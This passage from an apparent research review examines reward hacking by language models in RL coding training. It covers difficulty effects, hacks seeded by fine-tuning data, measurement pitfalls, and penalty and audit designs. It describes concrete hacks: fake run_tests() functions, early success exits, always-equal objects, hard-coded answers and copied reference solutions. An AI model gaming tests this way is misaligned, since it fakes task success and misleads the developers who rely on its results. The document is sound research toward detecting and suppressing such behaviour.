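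Differences in starting point and length of training probably also explain much of the variation between the language-model experiments. In the digit task, more than half of the passes were hacks before GRPO began, and correct solutions nearly disappeared within 320 responses. Qwen3-4B began the LeetCode task with almost no hacks and found the loophole only after more than 20,000 responses. Its programming improved until then. Wong and colleagues put its solve rate at about 35% when hacking takes off, compared with 20% on the training problems at the start. The measured damage would therefore be very different at step 60 and step 200.

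### Harder problems lead to more hacking

A hack has less of an advantage over an honest attempt when the model can solve more of the problems. With the LeetCode rewards, a hack earns 3.5 points. An honest attempt that compiles earns, on average, 0.5 points plus 3 times the solve rate, which is 1.1 points at a solve rate of 20% and about 2 points at 49%. The hack's advantage therefore shrinks from 2.4 points to about 1.5.

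Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by comparing their standard training problems (the hard set) with medium and easy sets of the same size. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved on average 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They trained for 400 steps with ten random seeds and used the same test problems throughout. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses or if correctness fell below half its original level.

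Without a remedy, every run on the hard set hacked, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Even among runs that hacked, the models trained on the easy set solved 4 percentage points more of the test problems with the loophole closed. Wong and colleagues then extended the easy runs to 800 steps, and neither hacking nor performance changed much. Easier problems therefore seem to prevent some runs from hacking rather than just delay it.

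The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for prevention. Hacking occurred in all ten runs of one set and six of ten in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09, Fisher's exact test). The 70-step delay has a p-value below 0.001.

Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for each test passed, but the models ended up hacking about as much as they did without it. The first hacks appeared at about the same time as before and took slightly longer to spread, though this delay was not statistically significant. Partly correct programs raised the average reward in a group, which lowered the advantage of the early hacks.

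### Failed attempts, retreat and return

A low hack rate early in training doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay low. Wu and Tang found the same three-phase pattern with five random seeds for both Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. For roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the test function, but most of the rewrites contained real checks that the model's own solution failed. These responses received no more reward than ordinary wrong programs. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that, the rewrites returned, now with print statements in place of checks, and soon dominated.

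Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase helped the models learn what kind of output would pass. Their experiments don't test this, and the update rule offers a simpler explanation. A rewrite with real checks passes only if the solution satisfies them, so it becomes less common when other responses earn more reward. A rewrite that only prints always passes, but it may start out so rare that it takes many steps to spread. The apparent retreat could just be the period after the first kind of rewrite declines and before the second becomes common.

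To test whether a shortage of honest rewards causes the return to hacking, researchers replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly until the end of training. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still went back to hacking.

Changing the problems affects more than the supply of rewards, so Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Each step had 256 responses, and they set the limit at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct ones. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking, even Phi-4-mini, which had not done so on the easier problems without a limit. This is good evidence that reinforcing correct solutions holds hacking back, although the limit also slowed the models' progress at programming, which would itself make hacking more attractive.

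The pattern doesn't seem to be universal. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but Qwen3-4B almost never did before training. In the December LeetCode runs, Qwen3-4B's attempted and successful hacks rose together, without an early surge in failed attempts.

### Cheating in the fine-tuning data

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a hack that the model produces, so earlier training can matter a great deal. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 Countdown-Code solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the visible check, as a developer without access to the true reward would. This filter removes honest failures but keeps every successful hack.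 Fewer than 200 of the solutions (1.2%) were hacks.

Without this fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six models improved at the puzzles despite the loophole. After the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B also learned to hack, and their hack rates peaked at 80 to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 85.0% of its responses with ordinary sampling and in 96.3% when it always chose the most likely next token.

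To check that the cheating examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the data and repeated the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, even though the loophole was still open, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. A small number of cheating examples had therefore caused this model to learn to cheat instead of learning the task.

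In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions each, of which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks. Hacking began later with 5% than with the higher shares. With 5%, the hacking rate also levelled off lower in two of the models, at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45 to 52% in both with the higher shares. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares.

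Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, not just their number. This experiment can't establish that by itself, because every dataset had 2,000 solutions, so a higher proportion also meant more hacks. But a comparison with the larger dataset gives some support. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in less than 20% of its responses after training on nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but in about 80% after training on only 100 hacks among 2,000. The larger dataset also contained many more correct solutions, which may have made the model less likely to hack.

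Fine-tuning may also affect how a model cheats. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without fine-tuning, always changed the target. But these are different models, so the fine-tuning data may not be the reason for the difference.

### Runs that never turn to hacking

An open loophole doesn't always lead to hacking, even over a long run. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero in Countdown-Code even after fine-tuning on data that included hacks, and Khalifa and colleagues can't determine why. Phi-4-mini didn't start hacking on easier LeetCode problems, and neither did four of the ten Qwen3-4B runs on the easy set. None of these runs used a method to suppress hacking.

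Unmitigated runs that don't turn to hacking make it easy to overestimate a remedy. If 40% of unmitigated runs are like this, a remedy with no effect will appear to work in 40% of single runs, and in all of three runs about 6% of the time. A fair test therefore needs several unmitigated runs with the same model, problems and number of steps, and most of them must turn to hacking.

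## How can less hacking be told apart from less capability?

A remedy can lower the hack rate either by stopping the model from gaming the tests or by making it pass less often. For example, a model that fails every test has a hack rate of zero, but it may have lost the ability to pass by any route.

The invented example below gives counts for 100 responses from each of three models. One was trained without a remedy for reward hacking, and models A and B were each trained with a different remedy.

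| | Correct | Hacks | Failures | Visible pass rate | Hack share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated run | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 75% |
| Model A | 20 | 5 | 75 | 25% | 20% |
| Model B | 5 | 15 | 80 | 20% | 75% |

Both remedies lower the hack rate, from 60% to 5% for model A and to 15% for model B, but model B's drop reflects lost capability. Model A still solves 20 problems, and hacks now make up only 20% of its passes. Model B produces a quarter as many correct solutions and a quarter as many hacks as the unmitigated model, so hacks make up the same share of its passes as before. The visible pass rates, 25% and 20%, hardly distinguish the two models.

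The hack share of passes gives the right answer here, but it can also mislead. If a model still produced 60 hacks but solved all 40 of the other problems instead of 20 of them, the share would fall from 75% to 60% without any reduction in hacking. Model A's 75 failures should also be checked, because if most of them were broken attempts to rewrite the tests, the model would be cheating less successfully, not less often.

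No single rate can distinguish less hacking from less capability, so researchers hold something fixed when they compare models. "Matched pass rate" can describe several such designs, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

### Training the same model without the loophole

The no-loophole baseline uses the same model, problems and amount of training as the run it is compared with. The comparison is more informative if the runs also share random seeds. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues start all runs in a comparison from the same saved model and give them the same problems at every step, which lets them compare results problem by problem. They compare remedies this way, but the same pairing would suit a no-loophole baseline. Even with a shared seed, the models write different responses after the first update, and chance differences accumulate from there, so researchers still need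 several seeds.

Wu and Tang extend the baseline by applying each remedy with and without the loophole. Without the loophole there is almost no hacking to suppress, so any real loss of accuracy must come from the remedy interfering with ordinary learning. With the loophole, surviving hacks can also lower accuracy, so a loss that appears only in that condition suggests that some hacking has survived.

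A model that matches the baseline's accuracy may still be hacking. It could solve as many problems as the baseline when the loophole is closed but exploit the loophole whenever it is open.

### Open for hacking, closed for correctness

For this reason, Wu and Tang measure the hack rate when the model can write to the test function and accuracy when it can't. Because the two figures come from different sets of responses, they don't add up to a visible pass rate and can't be used to calculate what share of passes are hacks. Accuracy measured without write access can also understate the ability of a model that writes fake tests out of habit.

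The true pass rate with the loophole open would be a useful third figure. If a model solves 20% of problems with the loophole open and 35% with it closed, the open loophole prevents correct solutions on about 15% of problems. If it solves 20% either way, its hacks are probably on problems it can't solve, and removing them would not by itself produce more solutions.

### Counting only the responses that pass

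When Khalifa and colleagues test their Countdown-Code models on ordinary programming problems, they measure hacks as a share of the responses that pass the visible tests. They argue that reward hacking concerns how a model obtains its reward, and a response that fails the visible tests has obtained none. Dividing by all responses would mix the tendency to hack with general ability, so a model that failed every problem would seem resistant to hacking even with no evidence that it was.

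Dividing by passes doesn't hold the problems fixed, though, because different models pass different problems. Suppose 50 problems are easy and 50 are hard, and hacks make up 10% of the model's passes on the easy ones and 90% on the hard ones. If the model passes 40 easy and 40 hard problems, it has 4 + 36 = 40 hacks among 80 passes, or 50%. If it later passes 40 easy problems but only 10 hard ones, it has 4 + 9 = 13 hacks among 50 passes, or 26%. The overall share of hacks has almost halved, although the share on each kind of problem hasn't changed.

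Counting hacks only among passing responses also misses failed attempts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 submitted about 30 "heuristic" solutions, which typically search exhaustively on small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones. About 24 of the 30 came from runs that failed at least one visible test, so a count of passing responses would have missed them. It would also have missed at least two of the agent's three attempts to hard-code test answers.

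The share of passes that are hacks is less certain when there are few passes. With 5 hacks among 25 passes, the 95% interval for model A's share runs from about 9 to 39%. With 15 hacks among 20 passes, model B's runs from 53 to 89%. The two shares are still clearly different, but a subtler difference would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

A similar problem arises when researchers count only the attempts without a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and calculated how often each model won when it didn't hack. In a separate experiment, most models hacked more as the games became harder. If a model hacks the hard games, its hack-free games are mostly easy ones. With the hidden file available, grok-4.1-fast hacked in 56.3% of its trials, each a series of three games,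 and won 66% of its hack-free games. gpt-5.4 never hacked and won 60%. These figures don't show that grok-4.1-fast is the better player, because its hack-free games may have been easier.

### Comparing models on tasks that all of them pass

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, account for the selection of problems by comparing models only on tasks that they all passed. One of their cases is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks on which some agents copied the reference solution from the project's version history. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt cheated. Anthropic's Fable 5 had violations on 36 of 49 passed tasks (73%), and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 4 of 36 (11%).

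Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the tasks that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. Fable 5 also cheated on 24 of the 36 tasks that both models passed, or 67%. The change in which tasks were passed therefore explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall in the cheating rate. On at least 20 tasks where Fable 5 cheated, Fable 5.1 passed without a confirmed violation. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that Fable 5.1 is better behaved, because access to the version history may have differed between the runs.

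If the hacking rate still falls in this comparison, the fall can't come from one model passing fewer tasks. However, the comparison can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the 100 responses in the first example answer 100 different problems, and model A solves the same 20 problems as the unmitigated model and hacks 5 of the same 60. Both models pass those 25 problems and hack 5 of them, so both have a hacking rate of 20%. The comparison shows no change even though model A has stopped hacking on 55 problems, because model A now fails those problems honestly and the comparison only includes problems that both models pass.

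Model B would also look unchanged, because each model hacked 15 of the 20 tasks that both passed. The design is therefore informative only if the newer model can solve some of the problems that the older one hacked. Including more models also leaves fewer tasks that all of them pass.

### Comparing models with equal pass rates

Researchers could instead compare saved models, or runs with different penalty strengths, that have equal pass rates. The choice of pass rate matters greatly. Hacks and correct solutions add up to the visible pass rate, so if two models have the same visible pass rate, the one with fewer hacks must have correspondingly more correct solutions. Model A could not be compared with the final unmitigated model in this way, because its hacks turned into honest failures, which lowered its visible pass rate from 80% to 25%.

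To match on true pass rate, models only need to solve the same number of problems. Model A matches the unmitigated model at 20% and hacks far less. Model B passes only 5%, so it doesn't match, and this comparison can't show that it is an improvement.

Models with nearly equal true pass rates can be at very different stages of training. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on software repositories with loopholes, then tested it on 120 other tasks that also had loopholes. Before training, the model solved the task in 9.1% of attempts and never hacked. After training without any remedy for hacking, it solved the task in 9.5% of attempts and hacked in 83.0%.

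A single training run without mitigation can reach the same true pass rate twice, once while the model is learning to program and again when hacks replace its solutions. A successful remedy would seem to have no effect when compared with the early checkpoint, because neither model hacks, and a large effect when compared with the late one. Researchers therefore need to decide how they will choose checkpoints before they see the results, and should also compare models after equal amounts of training.

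Lu and colleagues also report pass@8, the share of tasks for which at least one of eight attempts is correct. It was 24.2% before training and 21.7% after the unmitigated run. Pass@8 helps show whether the model can still solve a task at all, even if it rarely does so in one attempt.

Li and colleagues compared models whose true pass rates happened to match. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode with two remedies that penalised caught hacks equally but differed in which passes they checked against the real tests. On 119 unseen problems, one remedy left hack rates of 0.1 to 0.3% across three seeds, and the other left 49.1 to 62.2%. The true pass rate of the models with little hacking was 1.3 points lower than that of their counterparts with the first seed, 1.5 points higher with the second and 0.7 points lower with the third. The 95% intervals on these differences extend by 2 points or less in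 each direction. Lost ability therefore can't explain a gap of about 50 points in hacking. But the true pass rates might easily have differed, which would have made this comparison impossible.

### Hacks depend on ability even when attempts don't

A response that games the tests counts as a hack only if its solution is wrong, so a model that rewrites the tests every time still has a low hack rate on problems it can solve. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 353 unseen LeetCode problems and divided the problems into thirds by how often the shared starting model had solved them. The following are the results for the remedy that left hacking in place.

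| Problems | Hack rate | Attempt rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 1.9% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Hardest third | 31.8% | 94.0% | 60.3% |

The hack rate rises by 30 percentage points from the easiest third of problems to the hardest (95% interval 26 to 34 points), while the attempt rate falls slightly. Li and colleagues found attempt rates between 90% and 99% in every group of problems they examined, including those labelled hard in the dataset. An evaluation on easy problems would therefore have found hardly any hacking, even though the models rewrote the tests almost every time.

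This dependence can reverse the usual confound. A fake run_tests() function always passes, so if a model writes one every time, its response to each problem it can no longer solve changes from counting as correct to counting as a hack. The hack rate then rises as the model loses ability and falls as it gets better at programming, even though it still writes the fake function every time. Lost ability lowers the hack rate only where hacking takes skill, for example when the model must write tests that its own program can pass.

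Attempts can also reveal hacking that a remedy has only partly suppressed. With a milder correction, Li and colleagues found a hack rate of 0.17% on the easiest third of problems, but 9.6% of responses there still defined their own tests. In the three runs with the remedy shown in the table, at most 1.2% of all responses during the last ten training steps were correct and contained no attempt. So when training reinforced a correct solution, it nearly always reinforced an attempt as well.

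The attempt rate measures a visible feature of the response rather than intent, as Li and colleagues point out. Even a response that defines run_tests() with thorough, accurate checks counts as an attempt. Researchers also have to know what a hack looks like before they can count attempts at it.

Grouping problems by the starting model's results is a good way to compare later models with each other, because all of them are tested on the same groups, but it's less suitable for comparing them with the starting model. The starting model scores exactly 100% on the easiest third, probably because the same responses were used to choose the problems in that group. Later models score 97 to 98%. That small drop isn't good evidence of lost capability, since a fresh set of responses from the starting model would probably also fall short of 100%.

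### Deciding what counts as a hack

Every comparison so far assumes that researchers can recognise a hack. If they rely on hidden tests alone, they also count ordinary bugs as hacks. For EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. On the unambiguous problems, about nine runs from three agents passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Two were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were the kind of honest attempt that misses an unusual case or runs too slowly.

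Hidden tests also miss some bad solutions. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test because the test inputs were too uniform to expose them.

Gabor and colleagues had more success with language models as judges. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of hacking or heuristic solving. However, the reviewers examined 27 solutions, mostly those that at least one method had flagged, and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every method overlooked would probably not have counted as a miss.

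Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, combine tests with a search for the trick itself. They count a submission as a hack only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The code contains one of three known tricks: ending the test program early with a success signal, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or adding a configuration file that changes failures into passes.
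- The submission passes the ordinary, exploitable evaluator.
- It fails a strict evaluator on which the three tricks don't work.

Neither finding the trick in the code nor failing the strict evaluator is enough to show reward hacking. The code containing the trick may never run, or the solution may be correct without it, and a solution may fail the strict evaluator for reasons unrelated to cheating.

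The rule gives few false alarms but misses any trick that isn't on the list. This gap also affected the measure of correctness, because the strict evaluator used the same test inputs as the ordinary one, and programs with hard-coded answers could pass both. For the Qwen models, such programs accounted for most of the strict pass rate, so treating that rate as the true pass rate would mistake hard-coding for capability. Hidden tests therefore need inputs that the visible tests don't contain.

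Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval and LeetCode, and used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to judge whether a suspicious program copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them. They compared its labels with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is fairly good agreement but leaves room for error when hacks are rare.

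Luo and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting a pass as a violation only if the record of the run shows a concrete way of bypassing the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. They put other undeserved passes in a separate category. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, undeserved or violations, and they agreed on 31. The automated judges matched all 31 of those labels. This is reassuring for clear cases, but it doesn't show how well the judges handle the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed.

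Labelling errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the models. If a judge misses a fifth of the hacks from both models, the ratio between their hack rates is still correct. But if one model has learned in training to write hacks that the judge misses, its measured hack rate will fall even though it cheats as much as before. Evaluation labels should therefore come from a source that was not used in training.

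### How small a cost can 119 problems reveal?

The LeetCode environment has 119 medium and hard test problems in the version that Li and colleagues use. If a model writes one response to each and solves 20%, the standard error of its score is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 119) = 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is about twice that in each direction, so it runs from roughly 13 to 27%. For the difference between two such models, treated as independent, the uncertainty is about ±10 points. A remedy could lower the score from 20% to 15%, a quarter of the solutions, and the test would probably not detect it. A loss of 2 points amounts to two or three problems.

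Sampling more responses per problem reduces the uncertainty considerably, and so does comparing both models on the same problems. Li and colleagues did both, with 32 responses per problem, and reduced the uncertainty to between 1.5 and 2 points. But precision improves only with the square root of the number of problems, so they would need about 1,400 problems to reach ±0.5 points at 32 responses each.

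Those intervals apply to the particular models trained, and another run with the same remedy could end differently. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared their main remedy with a version that checks every pass. Across three seeds, accuracy differed by −2.1, 0.0 and +2.2 points, each with an interval of about ±1.5 points or less. The average difference is almost zero, but its 95% interval over training runs, calculated from those three values, is about ±5 points. The same calculation for the matched LeetCode models gives about ±4 points.

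Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a remedy doesn't reduce capability. Wu and Tang attribute the differences between remedies in their no-loophole runs to sampling variation. However, one remedy left Phi-4-mini solving 12.6% of LeetCode problems instead of 15.2%, about a sixth fewer. The gap could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a substantial loss of capability.

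In a non-inferiority test, a design familiar from clinical trials, researchers presume that the loss in capability is too large unless the data show otherwise. Before training, they state the largest loss they would accept, such as 2 points. They call the loss acceptable only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in score lies above −2.

Li and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between the matched LeetCode models for any of the three seeds. The intervals were −2.9 to +0.2, −0.4 to +3.5 and −2.3 to +1.1 points, so only the second seed would pass with a margin of 2 points, but all three would pass with a margin of 3. Because the choice of margin can change the conclusion, researchers have to fix it before they see the data. Li and colleagues did commit in advance to the runs, the main measure and the decision rule for each comparison, which prevents similar adjustments after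 the fact.

A sensible margin also depends on the baseline. A 2-point loss is small for a model that solves 60% of the problems. Llama-3.2-3B solved only 6.8% in Wu and Tang's no-loophole run, so the same loss would be almost a third of its solutions.

### What to look for in a paper

Before readers can believe that a remedy reduced hacking and not just ability, they need to find the following in the paper:

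- The numbers of correct responses, hacks and failures among all responses, from which readers can calculate any of the rates themselves.
- The number of hack attempts, including those in correct and failed responses, for easy and hard problems separately.
- A no-loophole baseline and several unmitigated runs with the same starting model, problems and training length.
- Hack rates with the loophole open and true pass rates with it both open and closed.
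- Labels from a source that the training didn't use, with human checks on unflagged responses as well as flagged ones.
- A maximum acceptable loss of accuracy, fixed in advance, and an interval that includes the variation between training runs.

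## How large must a penalty be, and can the correction itself cost accuracy?

A penalty lowers the reward of a caught hack, but the update uses the hack's advantage, which also depends on the other rewards in the group. A large cut in reward can therefore leave the advantage unchanged, while a slightly larger cut reverses its sign. The calculations here assume that every solution flagged as a hack is one, because detector errors raise separate problems.

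### Penalties within a group

The example group in the explanation of GRPO had four hacks with a reward of 3.5 each and 12 failures with a reward of 0.5 each, which gave advantages of +1.68 and −0.56. Suppose a detector catches all four hacks and the training code gives them 0.5, like any other failure. All 16 rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the update neither reinforces nor discourages the hacks.

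In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a reward of −2.5, which is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it (3 points). If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, this reflected penalty gives a caught hack 2b − a. The group mean becomes −0.25, so each hack lies 2.25 below it and each failure 0.75 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is still 1.34, gives each hack an advantage of −1.68 and each failure +0.56, exactly reversing the original update.

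Reducing the reward for caught hacks can leave their advantage unchanged. If they earn 2.0, their distance above the mean halves from 2.25 to 1.125, but the standard deviation halves too, so their advantage stays at +1.68. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage would fall to 1.125, which still reinforces the hack.

Groups that also contain correct solutions behave differently. In the table, group A is the group from the worked example, and group B has two correct solutions, two hacks and 12 failures. The detector catches every hack in both groups.

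| Reward for a caught hack | A: hack | A: failure | B: correct | B: hack | B: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no penalty) | +1.68 | −0.56 | +1.68 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 2.0 | +1.68 | −0.56 | +2.26 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +2.56 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| −0.25 | −1.68 | +0.56 | +2.49 | −0.95 | −0.26 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 | +1.94 | −1.94 | 0 |
| −11.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 | +0.95 | −2.49 | +0.26 |

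In group A, it matters only whether the reward is above or below 0.5. In group B, giving hacks the same reward as ordinary failures is enough to discourage them, because the correct solutions raise the mean. But as the penalty grows, the advantage of a correct solution shrinks from 2.56 to 0.95, and honest failures start to gain probability just because they aren't hacks. Li and colleagues show that when one response in a group of 16 receives an enormous penalty, its advantage approaches −3.75 and the advantage of every other response approaches +0.25, whether it is correct or not. A very heavy penalty could therefore slow learning on problems where the model produces both hacks and correct solutions.

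The failure reward has another weakness in the LeetCode environment, where code that doesn't compile earns 0. If the other responses in a group fail to compile, a caught hack that earns 0.5 has the highest reward and gets a positive advantage. A reward of −2.5 is the lowest in any group, so it can never reinforce a hack.

### Treating a hack as an ordinary failure

Giving hacks the same reward as failures is a natural choice, and developers of coding agents use it. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a training method that gives both confirmed hacks and failures a reward of 0 and calculates advantages as Dr. GRPO does. Like DAPO, it trains only on groups that contain both successes and failures. A group whose only passes were hacks therefore drops out of training, so the method discourages a hack only when another response in the group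 solved the task. On a task that the model can't yet solve, the method stops reinforcing the hack but doesn't make it less likely.

Li and colleagues describe HackFree-GRPO, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2027, as a method that scores every response with a fixed detector, then discounts or filters out the suspicious ones. It also omits the division by the standard deviation. The submission itself shows that a discounted hack can keep a positive advantage, as in the example with a reward of 2.0.

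Li and colleagues compared the failure reward with the reflected penalty in the LeetCode environment, checking every passing response against the real tests. In the last ten of 40 steps, hacks made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of responses across three random seeds with the failure reward, and there were none with the reflected penalty. Responses that replaced run_tests(), including correct ones, made up 43.0%, 1.8% and 15.1% with the failure reward and at most 0.12% with the reflected penalty. Both rates were lower with the reflected penalty in every seed, but the differences varied too much for three seeds to establish their average size.

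Hacking survives under the failure reward even when the detector catches every hack, because groups where all the passes were hacks produce no update, and correct solutions that also replace run_tests() still reinforce the replacement. In the seed with the most remaining hacks, such solutions made up another 16.3% of responses. The reflected penalty doesn't punish these solutions either, but it punishes the replacement in wrong responses strongly enough to remove it.

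### Choosing which passes to check

Running hidden tests on every response can take too many resources, so the main experiments limit the number of checks, or audits. Only responses that pass the visible tests need an audit. A caught hack gets the reflected penalty, while a passing response that isn't audited keeps its full reward, even if it is a hack.

On LeetCode, Li and colleagues trained a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-4B, using 16 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. On Countdown-Code, they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 32 problems per step and 8 responses per problem. Both experiments started from an unmitigated run at the point where about a quarter of its responses were hacks, and continued for 40 steps. The budget was 33% of the visible passes on LeetCode and 28% on Countdown-Code. Countdown-Code gives a reward of 1.2 for a pass and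 0.2 for a readable failure, so the reflected penalty gives a caught hack −0.8.

Their preferred design checks every pass in the group with the fewest passes, then moves to the group with the next fewest, and so on until the budget runs out. It starts with these groups because each check that finds a hack there changes the hack's advantage more. In a group of 16 where a hack is the only pass, one check changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. In a group with 12 hacks and four failures, each of 12 checks changes one hack's advantage from +0.56 to −0.56. Checks in groups with few passes also find hacks more often.

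Li and colleagues prove that this order minimises the total advantage left on hacks in a single update, among designs that check whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and use one fixed penalty. The proof requires that a check never becomes more valuable as the number of passes rises, which held exactly or nearly so in the batches they examined. However, the best design for a single update may not be the best over a whole run.

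In LeetCode, checks that started with the groups with the fewest passes removed hacking within about ten steps in all three seeds, and at most 0.16% of responses in the last ten steps were hacks. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget, left hacks at 36.3 to 51.7% of responses. Checking individual passes at random left 45.6 to 55.8%, about the same as the 53.4% without any checks. Starting with the groups with the fewest passes also used only about half as many checks as either random design, because a budget set as a share of passes shrinks once hacks stop passing. In Countdown-Code, the single run that checked groups in random order ended with 50.1% hacks, compared with 0.08% for the run that checked the groups with the fewest passes first.

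Checking the groups with the fewest passes first doesn't help if the penalty is too weak. In another comparison, with one run per condition, Li and colleagues checked eight LeetCode groups at every step. With the failure reward, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left a late hacking rate of 46.4%, slightly higher than checking eight random groups (42.5%). With the reflected penalty, the same choice of groups left a rate of 0.04%. Under the failure reward, a group containing only hacks and failures contributed nothing to training, while unchecked groups with many passes kept reinforcing their hacks.

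### How much checking is enough

Hacking can persist if the budget is too small, even with the right order and penalty. When Li and colleagues lowered the LeetCode budget to 20% of the passes, hacking still fell below 0.3% in both seeds. At 10%, hacking ended at 40.2% and 45.0%, because the corrections in a few groups could not outweigh the reinforcement of unchecked hacks in the other groups.

A heavier penalty did not reliably make up for this. With a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks and a 10% budget, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but rose to 10.2% by the end of the 40 steps. When training continued with the optimiser reset, hacking reached 44.9% within ten more steps. The heavier penalty may have helped so little because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the extra severity when all the passes are hacks. In that case, as the table above shows, −2.5 and −11.5 have the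 same effect.

Multiplying the correction after this division did work. Li and colleagues multiplied the change in advantages from each check by 3.1. In the one run they tried, a 10% budget then reduced hacking to 0.04% with 456 checks, compared with 1,385 at the 33% budget.

The penalty's effect also depends on which responses are checked. With a reward of −11.5 and a higher checking budget of 40%, hacking late in training was 32 to 39 percentage points lower with random checks of individual passes than with random checks of whole groups. One caught hack with so low a reward shrinks the advantage of every uncaught hack in the same group, whereas whole-group checks do not affect unchecked groups. Even so, hacking was back at 13.7% by the end of one of the two runs with individual checks.

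Li and colleagues tested whether a simple calculation from the starting model could predict these outcomes. For about 1,000 problems, they added up the advantages that hacks would receive under a given design. A negative total predicted suppression, and a positive total predicted continued hacking. This was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded the prediction in advance. But a more negative total didn't always mean less hacking. A rule that adjusted its checks during training to make the total as negative as possible ended with more hacking than the simple fewest-first order.

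The successful designs showed no relapse like the one in the heavier-penalty run during their 40 training steps, but Li and colleagues did not test whether hacking returns over longer training.

### Accuracy in LeetCode barely moves

Li and colleagues found no sign that suppressing hacks damaged the ability to program. There was no detectable difference in problems solved between the LeetCode models that stopped hacking and those that continued. During the last ten steps, the true pass rate with the fewest-first order was 1.6 points lower than with random order in the first seed, 0.7 lower in the second and 1.6 higher in the third, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points. The differences on unseen problems, described in the discussion of matched pass rates, were just as small.

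This is only limited evidence that the remedy is harmless, because accuracy on unseen problems hardly changed even in the runs where hacking spread to half of all responses. In this environment, 40 steps may be too few to reveal a difference between good and bad corrections. The models trained with random group order were also still writing real solutions alongside their fake tests, so hacking had not yet replaced much of their programming.

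### Two corrections that remove hacking and lose accuracy

In the more informative experiment, on Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared the fewest-first order with two statistically unbiased corrections, whose average effect over many random choices of checks equals the effect of checking every pass. Such a correction should give a developer the benefits of full checking with only a fraction of the checks.

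One of them checks each pass with a probability of 28% and makes the penalty on a caught hack large enough to compensate for those that go unchecked. A caught hack receives

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94

instead of −0.8. An unchecked hack keeps its 1.2. On average, a hack then earns 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, as it would if every pass had a check. This calculation works for rewards but not for advantages divided by the standard deviation, so Li and colleagues left out that division. In a run that kept it, 19.1% of late responses were hacks, compared with 0.8% without it.

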